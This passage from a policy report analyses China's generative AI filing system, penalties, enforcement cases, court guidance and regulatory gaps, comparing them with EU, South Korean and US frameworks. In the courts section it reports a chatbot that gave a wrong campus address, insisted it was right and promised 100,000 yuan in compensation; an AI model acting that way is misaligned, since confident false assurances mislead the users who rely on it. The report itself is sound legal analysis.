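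A company that has trained a language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to file if the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Few companies could safely assume that a general-purpose chatbot can't do either, since users can ask it about politics.

Providers apply through the internet regulator where they are based, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The Hangzhou company has to complete the national filing because it trained its own model, while a competitor that only calls a model already on file can register with the local office. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the deep synthesis rules also require both service providers and the firms that supply their technology to file their algorithms. The company will therefore probably have to file twice with the CAC, once for the algorithm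 and once for the service.

The main document in the second filing is the self-assessment report, which gives the company's results against the safety standard, GB/T 45654. The company normally attaches its user agreement, data annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions. The provincial office reviews these papers, tries out the model and may ask for changes. It then sends the application to the CAC in Beijing for a second review. Officials test the model with questions they choose themselves, so it can fail even if it passed the company's own tests.

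The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms give officials 30 working days to process an algorithm filing once the documents are complete. The generative AI measures set no deadline, and companies generally allow several months.

Some companies pay for help with compliance. TC260-003 let a provider hire an outside body to carry out its assessment, and law firms and consultancies help with the paperwork. Some of this help comes from abroad. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a web page from a firm in Lansing, Michigan, has a short questionnaire to help companies work out which of three filing types they need. An experienced adviser can catch real faults before officials do. But clients pay advisers to get their filings accepted, so advisers have little reason to look for problems that officials are unlikely to notice.

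### The number of filings

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 applications had registered locally. The table combines the CAC's totals with earlier figures from MLex and from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The rows for the period up to the end of 2024 and for March to August 2026 are calculated from the totals.

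| Period | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–August 2026 | 316 | 250 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

National filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to 66 a month in September and October 2026, and registrations rose from about 28 a month to 112. The faster growth in registrations suggests that more companies are building on models that officials have already examined. This saves work for companies and officials, but a fault that officials missed in one model can reach many products.

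The latest two-month batch of filings included three services that run on phones and one human-like companion. Only one service changed its filing details in that period. The more than 1,000 services must have had many more model updates than that, and each important update requires a new safety assessment. Because an update does not necessarily change the details on file, the public record is little help in checking whether companies carry out these assessments, and the low number of changes is not proof that they skip them.

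The CAC's notices list completed filings but not refusals or withdrawn applications, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. A high rate could mean that companies prepare well, officials are lenient, or weak applicants give up early.

Once the chatbot is running, the company must display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's information page. App stores, journalists and competitors can easily spot a service that has no number.

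### Who can act after launch

The CAC and its local offices remain the main regulators. Their national campaign against AI misuse, which began in April 2026, also targeted services that had not filed, weak content review and poor management of training data, according to Legal 500. In June, the CAC opened a platform for public complaints about AI.

MIIT can act against apps through its provincial communications administrations. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, records that in February Jiangsu's administration published its first list of the year of apps that infringed users' rights. The police handle fraud, deepfake offences and other crimes. They can also pursue a provider that refuses an order to fix serious security failings, which is punishable by up to three years in prison.

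SAMR and local market regulators handle misleading advertising, unfair competition and consumer protection. Sector regulators can act if the chatbot's customers are banks or hospitals, as the financial regulator did when a chatbot promised guaranteed returns on deposits.

These agencies do not need to show that a provider breached an AI standard. For example, if the Hangzhou company's chatbot leaked users' medical histories, officials could rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, regardless of the model's safety test scores.

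### Maximum penalties

The largest fines come from general laws:

| Law or rule | Example of a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | Serious misuse of personal data | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover; 1 million yuan for responsible individuals |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Failure to stop banned content, with especially serious consequences | 10 million yuan; 1 million yuan for responsible individuals; closure of the service |
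| Data Security Law | Mishandling of core state data | 10 million yuan; loss of business licence |
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Seriously misleading commercial claims | 2 million yuan; loss of business licence |
| Advertising Law | Advertising that offends public decency | 1 million yuan; loss of business licence |
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Failure to file | 100,000 yuan; suspension of updates |
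| Measures on generative AI | Breach that no other law punishes | Suspension of the service; no separate fine |

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised the top fine for failing to stop banned content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million. Fines in the highest range, which starts at 2 million yuan, apply only when the consequences are especially serious. A provider that corrects an ordinary lapse promptly may receive only a warning.

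Ten million yuan is roughly $1.4 million, which would hurt a start-up but is negligible for a company the size of ByteDance. Suspension would be a greater threat to a large provider, because users can switch to a competing chatbot within minutes. The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the seven departments removed them from the final version. Officials enforcing the final version can therefore fine a company only if it has breached another law.

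The amendment also added Article 20, the law's first provision on AI. *AI Safety in China* explains that the article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. Article 20 is in the chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers, so a company that released an unsafe model would not violate it, though it might violate other parts of the law.

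The Standardization Law sets no separate penalty for breaching a mandatory standard. Article 37 refers officials to other statutes, including those on product quality and consumer protection. So even for a mandatory standard, the size of a fine depends on a law that usually does not mention AI.

### Published cases

Chinese regulators publish "typical cases" to show businesses what to avoid. Eight actions in 2026 have enough detail to classify:

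| Date | Authority | Conduct | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published February | SAMR (five cases) | Unfair competition involving AI | Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Unfair competition found |
| April | CAC | Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI did not label content properly | Labelling rules, backed by mandatory standard GB 45438 | No fine reported |
| June | Market regulator in Kecheng, Quzhou | A bar's AI-generated advert showed a sexualised nurse | Advertising Law | 300,000 yuan |
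| Published September | Market regulator in Changping, Beijing | An AI presenter claimed that ordinary food improved immunity | Anti-Unfair Competition Law | 5,000 yuan |

Seven of the eight cases are based on general laws. The ByteDance case is the only one in which a standard probably played a part, and none of the eight is based on GB/T 45654.

The five February cases probably include two that Legal 500 describes, in which businesses misused the DeepSeek name and advertised a "ChatGPT Chinese Version". Both involved sellers deceiving customers, and an AI safety standard would have added little.

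The same is true of the two cases with fines. The bar case comes from Xinhua's *市场监管总局公布7起涉导向违法广告典型案例* (2026), which also reports that market regulators handled 33,754 advertising cases in the first nine months of the year and collected 165 million yuan, or about 4,900 yuan per case. The bar paid roughly 60 times that average. But the Advertising Law sets a minimum fine of 200,000 yuan for offences against public decency, and the other six cases in the announcement, most of which do not mention AI, led to similar or larger fines.

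The presenter's case was Beijing's first of its kind under new rules on livestream selling, according to Xinhua's *市场监管总局发布一批网络食品销售虚假宣传典型案例* (2026). In the same group of cases, a Shenzhen company paid 250,000 yuan for claiming that ordinary food cured high blood pressure and other conditions. Some elderly customers stopped taking their medicine and suffered brain haemorrhages. The fines seem to differ because of the harm done rather than the use of AI.

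Eight cases are a small sample, and regulators chose which ones to publish. GB/T 45654 also has a larger role than these cases show. When a model fails the official review, the provider normally has to fix it and try again, with no published penalty. A standard can therefore have a large effect before launch without appearing in an enforcement notice.

The bulk actions are harder to classify. Merits & Tree's digest lists a CAC operation in February against false information without AI labels. Neither that entry nor the published totals from the campaign that began in April show how many actions depended on a standard.

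### What the courts add

Courts can award compensation, which a filing decision does not provide. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). The 24-article opinion is not a formal judicial interpretation, but lower courts will probably follow it.

Under Article 3, a person or company is normally liable only if at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how serious the risks were, what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. They should also consider whether the user could have foreseen or controlled the result.

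The article does not mention technical standards, but a judge could still use one as evidence of reasonable care. China's first case about AI "hallucinations", or confident false answers, shows how this might work. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot insisted that the address was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that the user sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost.

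According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court accepted that the provider had taken reasonable care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong. Neither side appealed. CTILS dates the ruling to December 2025, while Liang dates it to January 2026.

GB/T 45654 would have helped the provider less in this case, because ordinary chatbots do not have to pass its tests for inaccurate content. A claimant who proved a breach of the standard would also have to show that the breach caused the harm. For example, checking too few items of training data would be careless, but it would not explain why a chatbot gave a wrong address.

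For AI in physical products, standards have a more direct effect. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026) that the opinion applies product liability to self-driving cars and similar machines, because they can injure people directly, and ordinary fault rules to chatbots. Under China's Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it fails a national or sector standard that protects health and safety. A carmaker whose system breached the new driving standard would therefore be in a much weaker position than a chatbot provider that missed a threshold in GB/T 45654.

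Article 7 adds a duty to respond when a chatbot defames someone or invades their privacy. Once the victim sends the provider initial evidence and proof of identity, the provider is liable if it fails to take prompt steps, such as stopping the output. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, argued that providers cannot predict and check everything a model might generate, according to The Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). The rule is fair to providers, but a victim who finds out late may have suffered most of the damage before the provider has to act. Courts can also issue urgent injunctions, for example against sexual deepfakes.

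Claimants also have difficulty getting evidence, since the company holds the training records and system logs. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and how the model works, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents or electronic data, the court may accept the other side's account of them. The reports and test records that companies prepare for filing could also be useful evidence, including against the companies themselves.

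When the court's judicial committee reviewed the draft, it wanted judges to restrain developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). The fault rule limits how far judges can go. It gives companies a reason to match the precautions others in the industry already take, but less reason to do more.

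### Duplicate demands

The Hangzhou company has to deal with several registers. Chinese websites need an MIIT registration and normally a police registration too, and the CAC's website displays both numbers at the foot of the page. A chatbot also has a filing number. These registers serve different purposes, and the MIIT and police registrations take little work compared with a safety assessment.

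The more burdensome duplication, between the algorithm and service filings, is within the CAC, so merging MIIT or SAMR into it would not help.

Several agencies may also investigate the same incident. If the chatbot leaked personal data, the CAC, MIIT and the police could all ask for an explanation. But under Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law, authorities may not fine a company twice for the same act. If the act breaks several rules, the company faces the highest applicable fine. One agency could still order changes after another had imposed a fine.

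### Is enforcement weaker because it is divided?

At launch, enforcement is quite unified. Local offices receive the applications, but the CAC makes the final decision on national filings, and one safety standard guides the assessment. MIIT cannot approve a model that the CAC has refused, so a provider cannot get approval by turning to a more lenient ministry.

Local registration is less uniform. Jiemian's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that Beijing had 352 registered services on 19 November 2026, including 106 new ones. ITBear's *上海生成式人工智能服务登记累计达278款* (2026) reports that Shanghai reached 278 the same month. The two cities probably account for more than half of the national total. They also announce registrations differently. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a Shanghai announcement of only five registrations.

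Beijing and Shanghai both have many AI companies, so these figures do not show that the two cities are lenient. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that in January the capital also had about 30% of the models on the national register, where the CAC makes the decision. But city governments treat high totals as an achievement, which gives local offices some reason to approve applications. The resulting risk of leniency is acceptable for registration because the underlying model has already been through national review.

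The division between agencies could matter more after launch. In the Quzhou case, the market regulator punished the bar for the content of the image in its advert. If the image had no AI label, the company whose tool generated it might also have broken the labelling measures, but enforcing those falls mainly to the CAC. The published account does not identify the tool or mention a referral, though the regulator may have passed the case on privately, or the image may have had a label. Even so, in a case like this one agency can see the evidence while another has the power to act, and no published rule clearly requires the first to tell the second.

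Divided authority also helps in cases like this, because market regulators have offices in almost every district and long experience with dishonest sellers. The CAC would probably never have noticed one AI presenter selling food in Changping, and handling every such case would leave it less time to regulate the models.

### Models and uses outside the rules

The most important gaps come from the scope of the 2023 measures, which cover services offered to the public in China.

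The first draft also covered research and development, but Teng (2023) reported in *Hong Kong Free Press* that the final version left them out. Teng quoted Jeremy Daum, who writes about Chinese law, as saying that strict controls had given way to promoting innovation. Under the final version, a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing it. This gap matters most for extreme risks, which could arise before any customer has used the model. The ministries that joined the CAC for the final text may have contributed to the narrower scope, but even a single regulator would have had no power under that text to demand a filing for such a model.

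Open models raise a similar problem, because publishing a model's trained parameters does not by itself count as providing a service to the public. If the Hangzhou company released its model this way, someone else could remove the safeguards and run it privately, and neither would need to file. A third company that used the model for a public chatbot would have to file.

The Supreme People's Court has also made open release safer for developers. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that, under the court's opinion, judges may excuse a developer that provides free, open-source code modules and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, defended this approach in CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), arguing that open source helps the technology develop and that the developer cannot control later uses. But the developer's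 lack of control could equally support more testing before release. It is also unclear whether a model's trained parameters count as a "code module".

AI Safety in China describes an article in *Science* by a group that included staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek and the lead drafters of both scholarly AI laws. The group noted that current rules exempt research and open-source release, and suggested more caution with the most advanced models because they could be dangerously misused.

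The measures apply to foreign companies that serve the Chinese public, but enforcement has gaps. The CAC can have services blocked if they break the rules, and the amended Cybersecurity Law allows authorities to freeze the assets of foreign organisations that seriously harm China's cybersecurity. Neither power does much to stop people from reaching foreign chatbots through a VPN, or small firms from quietly using them for their own work.

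Foreign companies that want open access to the Chinese market have a strong reason to file. Yicai reported on 9 November 2026 that Apple's AI service had completed filing for use on iPads and laptops. Apple sells devices in China and could lose a great deal if officials objected. A developer with no Chinese business has much less to fear from the CAC.

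## Comparison with integrated frameworks

A general AI law could close some of the gaps in the 2023 measures, for example by covering powerful models that a company uses only internally. It is less clear whether such a law would produce better safety standards or produce them sooner. The European Union and South Korea have passed general AI laws, with mixed results so far.

### How the EU AI Act uses standards

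The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for a given system.

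Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, assesses the results, and publishes a reference to each acceptable standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, Article 40 of the Act gives a system that meets the standard a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that the system satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not.

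Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and tests its data by the method in a harmonised standard. If a Spanish regulator later suspects bias, the regulator has to find a fault in the standard or in how the company applied it. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that used its own method would have the harder task of proving that the method was good enough.

GB/T 45654 has a similar practical influence in China, but no law there says what a company gains by meeting it.

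The lack of a standard also has a direct cost in Europe. Under Article 43, a company that makes a remote facial recognition system can assess the product itself if it fully applies harmonised standards. If it does not, or if no such standards exist, it has to pay an outside certification body to assess it.

### Who enforces the Act

Each EU country must name at least one authority to supervise AI products on its market and at least one to oversee certification bodies. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency, while Ireland named 15 existing authorities in September 2025, so an Irish company could face a more divided set of AI regulators than a Chinese one. Financial supervisors normally oversee high-risk AI in banks. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

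All these authorities apply the same text, though, and a product that has passed its conformity assessment can be sold in all 27 countries. The Act also sets its own fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. China's measures on generative AI set no fines of their own.

### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which missed the deadline. The first of its main drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment only at the end of October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip the final vote, aiming to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

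Even on that timetable, the standards would arrive more than two years after the Act entered into force and more than three years after the Commission requested them. They would give no presumption of conformity until the Commission assessed them and published their references.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, which would have tied the start of these duties to the availability of standards. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates, and their negotiators reached a deal in May 2026:

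| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

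In late 2026, the EU AI Act's bans and its rules on general-purpose models apply, but its rules on high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act, do not.

China's closest equivalent, GB/T 45654, took about 22 months from the start of drafting to approval, roughly half as long as the European standards will have taken. But TC260 was writing for one kind of service under one regulator. Part of the European delay comes from doing everything under one framework, which requires JTC 21 to cover every kind of high-risk system, reach agreement among standards bodies from more than 30 countries, and satisfy the Commission that each standard supports the law.

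When standards were late, the EU postponed the duties, while China let its rules on AI companions take effect without their standard. China's approach gives users some protection sooner. In the EU, a job applicant rejected by a faulty system will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, although existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

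The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately because they have no single use to classify. All providers of these models must document them and respect copyright law, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

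A code of practice fills in the detail until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts drafted it with input from nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began to apply. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that refuse, as Meta did, have the same duties but must show compliance in some other way.

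The code's safety chapter names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Under the EU's code of practice, developers set their own risk levels in advance, test the model, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. They report the results to the AI Office, which has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and impose fines since August 2026. The code sets no pass mark like the 90% rule in China's GB/T 45654. The EU can therefore require tests for extreme risks even though nobody can yet measure those risks well, which weakens the argument that China has to wait for better measurement.

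The code resembles TC260-003, the forerunner of GB/T 45654. Both were stopgaps, written within about a year, that companies had strong practical reasons to follow. They differ mainly in their legal basis. The EU Act requires developers to address systemic risks, so the code's drafters could not leave them out. TC260 was under no similar legal requirement, so it was free to drop its passage on long-term risks.

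The Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and research before that point is exempt. Companies that sign the code promise to assess risks during development too, but a model that is never released may still fall outside the rules, much as it does in China.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for almost all of it. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label realistic synthetic content, and manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Large foreign providers must have a representative in the country.

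The ministry supplied most of the detail itself, in an enforcement decree and guidelines that were ready at about the time the law took effect. This was much quicker than the European route because the ministry did not have to wait for a standards committee. Companies that already meet equivalent duties under certain sector laws, such as the one on digital medical products, do not have to meet them again. China's ethics review measures similarly exempt projects that already go through filing.

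South Korea's AI law is lenient. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The safety duties for advanced models start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the decree adds further conditions. When the law took effect, officials said that no existing model met them all. With one law and one lead ministry, South Korea got clear rules quickly, but its rules on extreme risks are not demanding. The science ministry also promotes the Korean AI industry, so, like MIIT, it has mixed incentives.

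### The United States

The United States has no general AI law. Its main federal standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary but, like voluntary texts in China, it can gain force when another rule relies on it. Under Texas's AI law, for example, a company accused of a violation can use its compliance with the framework as part of its defence.

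In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would limit state laws, and it opposed a new federal AI regulator. *2026全球AI立法大变局* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports that more than 20 states have AI laws, with 150 AI bills enacted in 2025 and over 1,500 under consideration in 2026. It also describes two bills from July 2026 aimed at extreme risks. One would let the Commerce Department halt a model that auditors found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, restrict and shut down those systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

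Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models. The Chinese rules do not cover risks from internal use, and the EU Act mostly leaves them out, even though the United States is the most divided of these four systems.

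But testing before release is still largely up to the companies. Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解* (2026) summarises a Council on Foreign Relations article which notes that developers decide who gets access to a model, when it is evaluated and what the evaluation covers. The article responds to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body. It recommends that setting standards, building test facilities and carrying out evaluations be separate functions. On this view, some division of authority is desirable because a body that both writes and runs a test has little reason to admit that the test is poor.

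### The four systems compared

| Measure | China | EU | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from rule to usable standard | Labelling: none. Generative AI: 6 months to a technical document, 20 to a national standard. Companions: at least 9 | General-purpose models: 11 months to the code. High-risk systems: at least 26 | Guidelines at about the time the law took effect | No federal rule to implement; voluntary framework since 2023 |
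| Bodies a chatbot developer answers to | CAC before launch; CAC, MIIT, police and market regulators afterwards | AI Office for the model; national AI and data protection authorities | Science ministry; privacy regulator | Federal consumer protection agency; state authorities |
| Legal certainty | Low for recommended standards, higher for mandatory ones | High once standards exist; deadlines have moved | Fairly high, with little experience of enforcement | Low across states |
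| Extreme risks | Guidance; some controls planned for agents | Binding duties for the most capable models | Binding duties, but a very high threshold | Binding in some states, including California |
| Ease of revision | Easy for technical documents; slow for mandatory standards | Easy for the code; amending the Act took several months | Ministry can change guidelines; government can change the decree | Easy for the NIST framework; varies by state |
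| Public access | Drafts usually public; mandatory standards free; some recommended ones published late | Code free; drafts open through national bodies; final standards usually sold | Free, mostly in Korean | Free, including drafts |

The times run from the date the rule took effect or, for the EU, entered into force. They do not measure quality, since a ministry can write a short text much more quickly than a detailed test method. The number of bodies is also a rough measure, because answering to three authorities under one law may be easier than answering to two that use different definitions.

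China does better than its reputation suggests on speed and, for mandatory standards, on access to the final text. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest can require free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but European standards bodies still normally charge for copies. China is weakest on extreme risks and also weak on legal certainty.

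A assessment of 24 countries suggests that China's shortage of tests is partly a common problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how ready the countries were to govern advanced AI. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the assessment, which does not rank the countries.

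### Did China drop its AI law?

Accounts of China's plans for a general AI law conflict. Some say the government dropped it in 2025, others that work has sped up. The plans themselves support parts of both accounts:

| Plan | What it says about AI | Is an AI law among the named bills? |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 and 2024 | A draft AI Law is being prepared for submission to the legislature | Yes, in preparation |
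| State Council, 2025 | "Advance" legislative work for the healthy development of AI | No; 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation |
| Legislature, 2025 | Legislative projects on AI's healthy development, as in 2024 | No, only the subject |
| State Council, 2026 | "Accelerate" comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI | No; 14 bills for submission and 28 in preparation |
| Legislature, 2026 | AI's healthy development among the preparatory projects | No, only the subject |

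The rows for 2023 to 2025 draw on AI Safety in China (2025) and the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025). The rows for 2026 come from China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a translation, and from the NPC Standing Committee's plan.

The AI Law disappeared from the State Council's plan in 2025 and has not returned, but AI has remained on the agenda. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, argued in 2025 that the government was moving toward a wider set of changes rather than giving up. She expected it to add AI provisions to existing laws, issue narrow regulations where needed, and build toward a general law later. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which includes articles on automated driving, fits her prediction.

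Official language became stronger during 2026. In March, the legislature promised more *research* on AI legislation in its annual report, according to Global Times (2026), and the justice minister, He Rong, said the same in Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no national AI law.

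An AI law still looks some way off. The State Council names the ministries that will draft each bill it plans to submit. For instance, the Ministry of Public Security is drafting the road traffic revision, and four financial bodies are jointly drafting the Financial Law. The State Council has not publicly named a ministry to draft an AI law. Chinese bills normally go through up to three readings, so an AI bill that first appeared in the 2027 plans might well not pass until 2028.

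Fragmentation may be slowing the AI law down. The State Council's 2025 plan requires ministries to consult one another fully if a bill affects another ministry's responsibilities. If the bill changes the division of responsibilities or creates a licence, the drafters also need the agreement of other departments, including the one that controls government staffing and structure. A law that settled who regulates AI would change the division of responsibilities and might create a licence. There is no direct evidence that a dispute between ministries has delayed the law, but one would expect such a delay under these conditions.

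### The scholars' drafts

Chinese legal scholars have not waited for the government. At least four groups have published drafts:

| Group | First published | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | August 2023 | Detailed law; a National AI Office; permits for AI on a "negative list" |
| Group led by Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law | March 2024 | Detailed law; extra attention to "critical AI" |
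| Nanjing University | April 2026 | Short "basic law"; details left to later rules |
| Zhejiang University | October 2026 | Protection of users, with simpler procedures for companies |

The CASS draft contains the best-known proposal for a single AI regulator. DigiChina held an expert forum on the draft within weeks of its release. The proposed National AI Office would coordinate AI regulation and issue permits for activities on a negative list, while AI outside the list would need only registration. Companies would benefit from applying to one office, and the office would find it hard to blame another ministry if it failed to stop a dangerous model.

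Zhang's group was less definite. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) refers repeatedly to the "main oversight department" for AI. The articles on development and users' rights give this department several jobs, including coordinating data for the industry and arranging for someone to take over a failing computing centre. The same department would thus still be partly responsible for both promoting and supervising AI.

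The Nanjing draft would change the division of authority least. AI Safety in China reports that it is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the two earlier drafts. It lists prohibited and high-risk activities and gives separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users, but intentionally leaves the details to instruments such as departmental regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed accompanying laws on risk, innovation and government use. Under the Nanjing draft, the ministries could continue to write most of the rules, but they would share a set of definitions.

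The Zhejiang group was particularly concerned about duplication. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), scholars said its draft AI law responded to companies' complaints about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on smaller firms. Those complaints are better evidence that duplication burdens companies than that it makes AI less safe.

### The case for a law, and the case against

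The strongest legal reason for a general law is that it could create an open licensing system with serious penalties, which the CAC's rules cannot do. These are departmental rules, which rank below laws and the State Council's regulations. They cannot create a licence, and a 2021 State Council notice generally limits their fines to 100,000 yuan. This helps explain why filing is formally only registration even though it often works like a licence, and why the largest fines for AI companies come from other laws. This reason for a general law has little to do with the number of ministries, since a statute could provide these powers whichever ministry ran the system.

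Departmental rules also carry less weight in court. In Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), the lawyer Zeng Lin explains that judges can use the generative AI measures as evidence of a company's duty of care, but not as the direct basis for deciding a copyright claim. The article argues that lawmaking by individual ministries, each focused on its own field, easily leaves gaps when risks cross fields. But it also reports some agreement among scholars that a law covering everything at once is unrealistic.

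In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS argues for delaying a unified AI law. He says industries use AI so differently that a law covering them all could become a list of vague principles. He would legislate by field first and pass a unified law once officials understood the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. He still wants to eventually move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking law. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University says legislation should focus on the overall framework, including who decides what and by which procedure. His view comes closest to treating divided authority as the problem a law should fix.

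Local governments provide some of the experience Zhi wants. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), from the official news magazine Liaowang, presents local AI laws as a way to explore rules that could later become national. The drawback is that companies may face different requirements in different cities during the experiments, as they already do with driverless cars.

Two articles in state media in April 2026 objected more bluntly, arguing that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, or that a systematic one was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Europe's experience gives this objection some support, since the EU had to amend its AI Act before most of the high-risk duties applied. But negotiators agreed on the new dates less than six months after the Commission proposed them, which is faster than the normal procedure for revising a mandatory Chinese standard.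 The EU's mistake was to set a deadline before it knew when the standards would be ready. A Chinese law could avoid this by having each duty take effect a set time after its standard is published, as the Commission originally proposed.

A single regulator would also have drawbacks. It would probably inherit the priorities of whichever body it grew out of, and it would need to hire or borrow the sector regulators' experts. The most useful change might be a more modest law that gives one body responsibility for extreme risks, including those from models that companies use internally, and leaves the sector rules largely alone. This would also spare lawmakers a fight over most of the existing division of work.

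### What comes from fragmentation, and what does not

The four systems compared here do not suggest that a single framework law is necessary or sufficient for strong safety requirements, though four are too few to prove much. South Korea has such a law, but the threshold for its rules on extreme risks may exclude every model that existed when the law took effect. California requires reports even on internal use, although the United States has no single framework law.

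Some of China's problems seem to come from divided authority, including the overlapping standards on AI agents, the uncertain connection between CAICT's safety tests and TC260's standards, and the lack of a clear duty for one regulator to warn another. A framework law could help with all of them. It would help less with the double filing inside the CAC, which the CAC could simplify now.

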